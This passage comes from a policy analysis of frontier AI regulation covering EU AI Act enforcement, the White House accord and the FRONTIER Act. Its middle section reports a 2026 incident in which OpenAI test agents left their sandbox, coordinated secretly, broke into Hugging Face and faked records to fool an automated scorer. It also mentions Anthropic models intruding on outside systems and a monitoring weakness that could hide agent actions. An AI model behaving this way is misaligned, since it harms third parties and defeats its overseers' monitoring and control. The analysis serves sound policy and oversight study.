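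The Commission asked more questions in November. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It received both companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

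In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would test the disputed exemption. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By then, the Commission had announced no compulsory evaluations, orders or fines.

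Four months is early for a fine. Christoph notes that the Commission opened cases quickly under its law on large online platforms but fined nobody in the first year. He thinks the early cases still made platforms take the law more seriously, and the same could happen with the AI Act. Even so, in December the Commission was still asking questions about the July break-in at Hugging Face.

### Staff and access

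The AI Office employs about 125 people, The New Indian Express reports, and the unit in charge of its new powers had 36 when those powers took effect, according to The Next Web. The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford. That may be enough people to read what companies send, but probably not to check much of it. An open letter that Uuk reports on asks the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

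The legal right to test a model may not be enough to get access to it. The EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiations before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, because the American government had restricted its distribution abroad. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* quotes an unnamed European official who expects this could happen again. That agency isn't the AI Office and didn't use Article 92, but the obstacle would be similar, because a fine can't make a company hand over a model if the company's own government forbids it.

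### A model that stays in California

Suppose a company in California trains a model above the European threshold and uses it only internally, to write code and run experiments for the next model.

The company would argue that it has placed nothing on the European market. The Act's preamble partly supports this argument. It exempts a developer's own model from the duties if the developer uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But the preamble also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model falls outside the Act because it stays in-house. The company's argument is weaker if the model writes code that runs a service with European customers.

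Now suppose the model breaks out and attacks a hospital in Lyon. On Regnier's reading, the Commission could act. It could demand documents and perhaps fine the company, but it would have no product to recall. If the company sells older models in Europe, it has a business there to protect and would probably cooperate. If it sells nothing in Europe, a fine would be hard to collect and the Commission would depend on American help.

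A sudden takeover would be hardest to prevent if it involved a model that its developer had not yet released. The model may be acquiring dangerous abilities, but it has not harmed any Europeans, and the Commission may not know that it exists. If the Act doesn't apply to the model at this stage, the developer has no duty under it to notify the Commission.

### The pull of the European market

Supporters of the Act hope it will also protect people outside Europe. Companies that want European customers follow European rules, and often find it cheaper to follow them everywhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. There are signs of this effect in AI. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that Anthropic has announced that future Claude models will put a hidden watermark in their text to comply with the Act.

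Safety work done during training should spread beyond the EU even more easily than a watermark. A developer can switch a watermark off for American customers, but training a second, less safe model for them would hardly be worth the money. Better protection of the weights also benefits everyone.

The Act's weakness is that a company can keep its models out of Europe. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its Llama models from Europe, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. A company that stayed out permanently would lose its European sales, but one that delayed a launch by six months would lose far less and could use the model internally in the meantime. A developer that believes its newest model will help it build a better one may value those months more than the sales. Access to the European market therefore gives companies a strong incentive to comply for ordinary products, but the incentive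 is weakest for the models that would matter most in a takeover.

### What the Omnibus delayed

In 2026 the EU amended the Act with a package called the AI Omnibus. The package did not change the duties for general-purpose models or the date their enforcement starts. From December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. But it postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

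Those rules have more to do with a slow takeover than with a sudden one. They require that a person can oversee and override AI used for tasks such as hiring and deciding who gets a loan. That person may not stop a gradual loss of human control, particularly if they nearly always agree with the system, but few other laws address the problem. Banks that use AI to decide on loans now have until the end of 2027 to comply.

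## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, running commands and writing code. Nobody had told these agents to attack anyone, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. Its monitoring had raised two alerts in the two weeks before the break-in, and California's SB 53 had been in force for six months.

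Most of the known facts come from two reports dated 26 August, one of them by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

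### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests from customers to measure the models' full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale.

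Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 are 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The research model rarely gave up, and the longer an agent worked without success, the more likely it was to try something outside the rules.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found that they could use a shared service that supplied their software as a message board. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and one agent gave the others hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began. More than 90 per cent quickly joined in. In their written reasoning,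 they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but also treated helping the other agents as a good reason to take part.

### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | By now, agents in training have reached the internet and are leaving notes for one another. An OpenAI team sees some of this around the same time. |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run take administrator rights over the shared service. A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
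| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic knocks the service out. Staff discover the intrusion, take the service offline and cancel the agents' credentials. |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the third day. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it. OpenAI, which is a customer, asks whether its own data is affected. |
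| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the test. It finds that its agents were probably the attackers and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21–29 July | OpenAI makes the incident public and shuts down the research model and its relatives, including one version that it had missed at first. |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. OpenAI's agents had gone from a single machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, but OpenAI didn't connect the break-in to its agents until nine days after it began. It found the connection while investigating an alert on 19 July that agents had broken into parts of OpenAI's own systems.

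Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. The most important came on 27 June, when staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and learned that the agents were using the shared service as a message board. They could have stopped the run at once. They have a partial excuse, since people who supervise a hacking test expect to see hacking. But they made the wrong judgement even though they already had the visibility and authority that a law would normally try to give an inspector.

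After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the models' reasoning and found that attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more frequent during an earlier training run that contributed to the research model. Some of these attempts had earned the model a better score, which reinforced the behavior. The models had also stated explicitly in their reasoning that they were trying to deceive the scoring system.

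OpenAI says, based on its own preliminary experiments, that its normal safeguards for customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. If that is correct, OpenAI had the tools to detect the attack but was not using them on its most dangerous work. This matches Kwon and Casper's warning about internal deployment.

### What the agents were after

Early accounts described the break-in as a search for test answers, and OpenAI's report still describes it mainly as that kind of cheating. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were primarily trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

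By their account, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board. But the agents assumed that the scorer would also read the record of each agent's work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face to get round this check, because the company seemed a likely place to find clues about the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check.

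The breach is more serious if the agents were learning to defeat oversight, by studying how people check their work and looking for ways to falsify the record, than if they were only breaking the rules of a test by stealing answers. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained faked records of what an agent had done. The fakes they found were small experiments, and the reasoning they read was about fooling the automatic scorer, never a person.

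That last point is only moderately reassuring, because people increasingly leave the checking to machines. The investigators themselves used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material in about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They say they can't rule out that it misled them.

Their investigation had other limits. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and agreed on the questions with OpenAI, but the company set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from their report. They couldn't question the research model. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI handled the incident, or what agents did to its systems after 13 July. But OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them far more data than it had at first. They also state that, except where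 the report says otherwise, no redaction hid anything important to their conclusions.

### What the authorities knew and did

California's AI safety law, SB 53, probably didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the senator behind the law, regards the omission as a mistake. The break-in injured no one. The faked records might count as a model deceiving its developer, but OpenAI could reply that they were small trials aimed at a scoring program.

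A duty to report the attack itself would have added little. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were responsible and told the public the next day. California's 15-day limit would have made a report due on 4 August.

A duty to report the June episode might have mattered more. With a 15-day limit, OpenAI would have had until 12 July, a day after agents broke into Hugging Face. With New York's 72-hour limit, it would have had to report by 30 June, eleven days before the break-in. Officials would still have needed the expertise to recognize the problem and the power to halt the test.

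Reporting deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident. OpenAI spent the autumn reviewing its models' past activity, and by 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A deadline would have produced those notices sooner only if the law had also required OpenAI to look for such activity.

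In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also unexpectedly interacted with the government websites of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports OpenAI's assurance that the models accessed only public information and compromised nothing. The Associated Press reported that these interactions happened in the summer, so the public learned of them only weeks later.

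OpenAI told the European Commission about the break-in before the public knew, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August, three weeks after the attack.

The main American response came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* says the FTC took its first steps before OpenAI's disclosure in July. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC confirmed the investigation on 30 September and sent both companies formal demands for information two weeks later. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws at about the same time, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

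Consumer law is not well suited to this breach. The FTC can investigate whether a company misled people about the safety of its products or treated them unfairly, but the research model was not a product and had no customers. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that companies should be liable for harm their products cause, and he compares AI to a tool that does what someone tells it to do. That comparison doesn't fit this case well, because the agents did something nobody had asked for.

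Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation on 9 September. He called it "reckless" to continue the tests after the early signs, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that he also objected to the limits on the outside investigation and to OpenAI's redactions.

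Another senator, Chris Van Hollen, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to the information they would need to assess its models. He had to ask, whereas safety inspectors in many other industries have a right to this kind of access. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied to the senators by pointing to the investigation it had already published.

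### Not only OpenAI

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its Claude models had also left their testing environments and got into three outside organisations, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* notes. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and that some dated to April, so at least one intrusion may have gone undisclosed for three months. In October, Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a killing.

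Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also set up unauthorised message boards, so one badly run test at OpenAI can't explain the whole pattern. Leading developers train models in similar ways, rewarding them for finishing long tasks, and OpenAI says that all current frontier models sometimes earn rewards by unintended means. A regulator that fixed the fault at one company would still have to expect it at others.

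### The pauses

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model, and of models derived from it, on 25 July. It paused work again in September, after another research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This pause was broader, covering the use of its frontier models inside the company and their reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores.

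During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its improved test environments. Some reached the live internet by using previously unknown software flaws. The company repaired the flaws and resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is weaker than claiming that agents can't get out.

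At the end of September the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI made these decisions without an order from California or the European Commission. The public had little chance to question the restart of training, because OpenAI announced it three weeks afterwards, on 23 October. California's law would also allow OpenAI to release the shelved model later, provided it published the required summaries and followed its own safety framework.

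The pauses show that a leading company will sometimes stop when it is frightened enough, even with rivals close behind. But eleven days is a small sacrifice, and a company might decide differently if the repairs took a year.

### How far this was from a takeover

The breach was far from a takeover. By Bengio and colleagues' strict definition, it wasn't a loss of control either, because OpenAI regained control within days of realising what was happening. The models ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could switch them off, and Hugging Face shut the agents out by ordinary means. The agents downloaded four private collections of code and some internal data, but they were trying to pass a test. Their activity fell sharply when many of the runs ended on 12 July.

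To take over, a model would need an aim that lasted beyond its test. It would also have to keep running on machines its developer didn't control and withstand a determined effort to stop it. The investigators did not examine whether these agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

Some details are still worrying. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not reliably combine the behaviours needed for loss of control over a long period in the real world. Five months later, agents spent five days coordinating, breaking into systems and experimenting with false records. They weren't reliable, since they crashed some of their own runs and never found a general way to fool the scorer, but they were closer to combining those behaviours than AI systems had been in February.

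On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights over the shared service. Agents also gained control of part of the company's cloud systems that day. Wijk and colleagues note that this kind of access could have let agents alter the message board's records before anyone copied them, but they think this is unlikely to have happened. As a model gains more control over its developer's computers, the developer can rely less on being able to monitor it or switch it off.

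### An early warning or a late one

One can read the breach as a warning that came in time, because the model was unreleased, the harm was limited, and enough evidence survived for outsiders to reconstruct most of the attack. It also changed some positions. OpenAI opposed California's earlier bill in 2024, but now wants SB 53 to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Its proposal, which Engadget quotes, concerns conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face. The best chance to prevent the attack was the episode of 27 June, which the proposal might not cover because the agents had compromised only a service that OpenAI ran itself.

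The other reading is that dangerous behaviour emerges before the rules to control it are in place. SB 53 was in force but did not catch the attack, Europe's enforcement powers began too late to apply to it, and the first compulsory audits in Illinois are due in 2028. The companies haven't solved the problem either. OpenAI's September escape came two months after it had begun rebuilding its defences. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this, according to the Straits Times.

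The second reading has more evidence so far, at least for public rules. By the end of the year, officials had opened inquiries and demanded documents, but OpenAI itself made the decisions that halted the models. The first reading could still turn out to be right if governments use the warning to write rules about what happens inside a company before release. Such rules can't depend entirely on someone recognising danger in the middle of a confusing test. A rule to stop any run once agents take administrator rights they were not given would have required very little judgement. OpenAI's staff had seen enough to apply it by 5 July at the latest, but the tests resumed two days later.

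## The White House accord and the bills before Congress

The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary cooperation from AI companies. Since June 2026 it has invited them to show it new models before release, and in September six companies promised President Trump that they would police themselves. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, but several bills would require outside audits and create a legal power to halt a dangerous model.

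### Review by invitation

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, directs officials to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer that takes part gives the government access to its model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. One clause rules out using the order to create compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

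Hacking ability matters for a takeover because a model would probably need it to escape. But the order's test doesn't cover whether a model deceives its developer or resists correction. The 30 days also come just before the model's release, and the company may already have used it internally for months. The order gives the NSA no power to delay the release if it finds something alarming.

The administration has kept the framework confidential. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, urged the president to publish it. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and let them influence the rules.

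Ten days after signing the order, the government required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline for everyone. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reports that the government's letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. According to Anthropic, the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the company called the flaws it had been shown minor. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

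The legal basis was export control. Governments typically use it for physical goods such as chips, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. The episode shows that Washington can get a model withdrawn within hours. But the directive didn't bar Anthropic's American staff from using the models in-house, where a sudden takeover would probably begin. The government also didn't have to publish a standard of proof or give the company a hearing first.

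### The accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CNA (2026) lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord fits on one page. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), it commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
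- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The accord applies during training, unlike most duties in the state laws. Its first layer also describes the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI's monitoring did raise an alert in June, and staff let the test continue. A second team might have overruled them if it had the authority to stop a run and knew when to use it. The four layers leave the company to decide whether the team has that authority and when it should use it.

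On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors will start work a month before the standards are due. The timetable has no date for finishing an audit.

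Even so, the companies are due to hire auditors only three months after signing the accord, a year before the first compulsory audits in Illinois. A government that needs something in place this winter has no other option.

The accord contains no penalty. A company that misses a date or ignores its auditor breaks a promise to the president, who might or might not retaliate. California could still fine a company for not following the accord's controls if the company had written them into the safety framework it must publish under the state's SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission might also act against a company that misled customers about its controls.

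The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Rivals that agree among themselves to slow down could therefore face lawsuits, while obeying a law that required them to slow down would be much safer.

The accord supports turning its commitments into law only "over time". In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal policy. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, by about 1 February.

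### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. It would have required frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes these fines but no power to halt a model. Developers would have had 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours in an emergency, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

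The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. Labour unions and consumer groups objected at once. The Democratic leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The sponsors then split up the package and introduced its safety rules on 23 July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

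The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers anyone who trains, or starts training, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It adds duties for "large" developers, which have had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. They must publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements (California sets none), and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they do.

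The "very large" tier covers companies with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over three years. These companies must also hire a licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether their precautions are adequate, including for models they use only internally. Precautions count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier who believes the developer's forecasts of medical cures and economic growth could therefore find the precautions adequate even for a very dangerous model.

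Counting spending partly fixes the problem with revenue thresholds, but the framework and audit duties apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and spending tests. A rich laboratory that sells nothing would therefore be exempt from them. It would still have to report incidents, and the government could halt its models, because those rules apply to every developer above the compute threshold.

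The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who can raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This is also a flaw, because the threshold may need to fall as algorithms improve, and Congress would have to pass another law to change it.

The incident rules are stricter than California's in an important respect. Developers must report any loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred, even if nobody is hurt. If lives are in imminent danger, they must tell the police within 24 hours. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI could have argued in June that agents on a message board were still under its control.

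Much would depend on the Under Secretary, who would write the rules, license the verifiers and review the reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises how little the bill does to set up the Under Secretary's office. The bill creates the office within a definition and funds it only through fees that cover the cost of registering developers. The June draft would have given an existing Commerce Department centre $300 million over three years.

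Trahan is revising the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't accepted her changes, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. The audits would then cover the work that might leave regulators the least time to react.

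### Anthropic's draft

In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a bill of its own. The text is private, and its terms are known mainly through Politico. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) bases its account of which companies the bill would cover on a framework that Anthropic published in June. That framework would cover companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Such a company could therefore be covered for its research spending even if it sells nothing.

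These companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular reviews by registered evaluators. They would also have to protect whistleblowers, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't require. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Developers would report major incidents to the department too.

| | White House accord | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
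|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Six signatories | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | All above 10²⁶ FLOP, with audits for large developers | Developers of very large models that pass a revenue or a spending test |
| Outside audit | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Every six months | Yearly, plus six-monthly reviews of the very largest | At regular intervals |
| Incident deadline | None | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Not public |
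| State laws | Unaffected | Three-year freeze on rules for development | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incidents | Overrides some on the same subjects |
| Who can halt a model | The company | No one, as reported | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |

### What would happen to the state laws

Preemption is the most disputed part of every bill. Technology companies argue that differing state rules are costly to follow, while most Democrats don't want to lose protections that states have already passed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to preempt state laws through a defence bill also failed, Tech Times reports.

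The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding disclosure, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk. The ban would have no expiry date. Despite the word "new", the clause is aimed at existing laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). California's whistleblower protection would probably survive, because employees' reports aren't among the listed subjects.

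If courts agree with the sponsors' summary, state duties would end as soon as the president signed the bill, because it doesn't delay preemption. But developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the government would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. For up to six months, a company whose model escaped might have nowhere official to report it. Congress could close this gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

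Trahan's revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. States could then go further, as Illinois did with its audits, and Congress could later copy what worked. In June, Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Whether Anthropic's own draft is strong enough to justify overriding the states depends largely on the power to halt a model.

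### An official or a judge

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This goes beyond California, where no official can order a halt, and it is clearer than the EU's power, which may not extend to a training run. The process has these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. In an emergency the company gets no warning.
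2. The company can ask for a hearing within the department, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence.
3. The Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days, with written findings, and renew it on new findings.
4. The company can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, D.C. Until then, courts can hear only constitutional objections.

Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could spend ten years in prison. By default, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. That would help in a case like the one in July, when OpenAI at first missed one version of the model it was shutting down.

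According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, Anthropic's draft would require Commerce officials to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model, even if they had concluded that it was about to cause a catastrophe. No other agency could suspend a model. The FRONTIER Act also makes its procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to halt a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

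The case for a judge rests partly on what happened to Anthropic. The government withdrew Anthropic's models in June without a detailed explanation, a few months after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk in a dispute over military uses. An official who answers to the president could use an emergency power to punish a company that had displeased him. Anthropic would benefit from limiting that power, but so would its competitors.

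### Could the test be met before harm?

Under Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts describes it, a judge could halt a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage would not qualify.

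In principle, the test can be met before anyone is hurt, because it concerns a risk of harm. Suppose evaluators find that a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and the developer plans to release the model next Monday. The evaluators can show a judge their results, and the release date makes the risk near-term, so the judge could reasonably stop the release.

Suppose an unreleased model takes administrator rights on its developer's network, as OpenAI's agents did in June. Nobody is hurt, and the company says it has fixed the problem. To meet the 50-casualty threshold, the government's lawyers would have to argue that the model will probably do it again, escape the network, and attack something like a hospital. The company's lawyers would dispute every step. Most judges would probably refuse the government's request, and in the June case they would have been right about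 the casualties. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

Suppose a third model has copied itself to servers abroad and is breaking into power stations. Proof is now easy, but the order binds the developer, which no longer controls the copies. As a model escapes, the evidence gets stronger while the order becomes less useful. The test therefore works better against a dangerous release than against a takeover that starts inside a company. It would hardly ever apply to a slow takeover, in which no single model poses an imminent threat.

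The published accounts of the draft don't specify how likely the harm must be, and a judge's ruling could depend on it. Suppose experts testify that a model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a million deaths within a month. The expected toll is 20,000, far above 50, but a judge who asks whether the deaths are more likely than not would still let the model run. Congress could settle this with one sentence telling judges to weigh both the size of the harm and its probability.

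CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the risk as "imminent", which could mean either that harm is about to happen or that a serious risk already exists. The FRONTIER Act is clearer, defining an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of the same scale of harm. Read literally, it lets the Secretary act as soon as such a risk exists, even if the harm may be a year away. That test is much easier to meet in time than one requiring harm to be imminent, though a cautious court might read the word "imminent" more strictly.

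Speed is another difficulty. In July OpenAI's agents reached the internet again on the 7th or 8th and began breaking into Hugging Face on the 11th. If an evaluator had finished an assessment on the evening of the 8th and taken the full 72 hours to report it, the department would have received the report on the 11th. Federal courts can issue temporary orders within hours, so the judge need not cause the delay. But an evaluator who visits periodically would probably not have been there that week.

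Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He is right about the halting power if the goal is to prevent a takeover, because an official who can act on preliminary evidence is more likely to act in time. But the FRONTIER Act arguably goes too far, because a company could lose 45 days before a court considered whether the evidence was sound. A better rule might let the Secretary halt a model immediately for a week and require a judge's approval for anything longer. A mistaken halt would then delay a developer by a week, so the Secretary could reasonably act on less proof than a judge would need to extend it.

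### Whether the rules should bind

The administration's main argument is competition. The June order credits America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* describes a 2025 plan that treats winning the AI race as essential to the economy and national security. If American companies have to wait for approvals and Chinese companies don't, China might be first to build the most powerful systems, which American rules wouldn't cover.

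This argument is strong against a licence for every model, which none of the three bills would require, but weaker against audits. A very large developer under the FRONTIER Act spends at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, so a $50 million audit programme would take at most about 1.5 per cent of that. An emergency order could delay a company by weeks, but only for a model that seemed likely to cause a disaster. The administration accepted a similar delay when it kept Anthropic's models offline for nearly three weeks.

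Some opponents of regulation also warn that it would protect the leading companies. The FRONTIER Act reduces this danger by limiting audits to companies with large budgets. Critics of the administration make the same complaint about its confidential review of models, so voluntary schemes can favour incumbents too.

The best argument for binding rules is that they would still apply when compliance put a company at a disadvantage. A company can easily honour the accord while the auditor finds nothing serious. But if the auditor recommends stopping work for six months, a signatory that agrees may fall behind signatories that refuse and developers that never signed. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it has backed a federal audit requirement. That support makes sense for a company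 that expects to be audited anyway and wants its rivals to be audited too.

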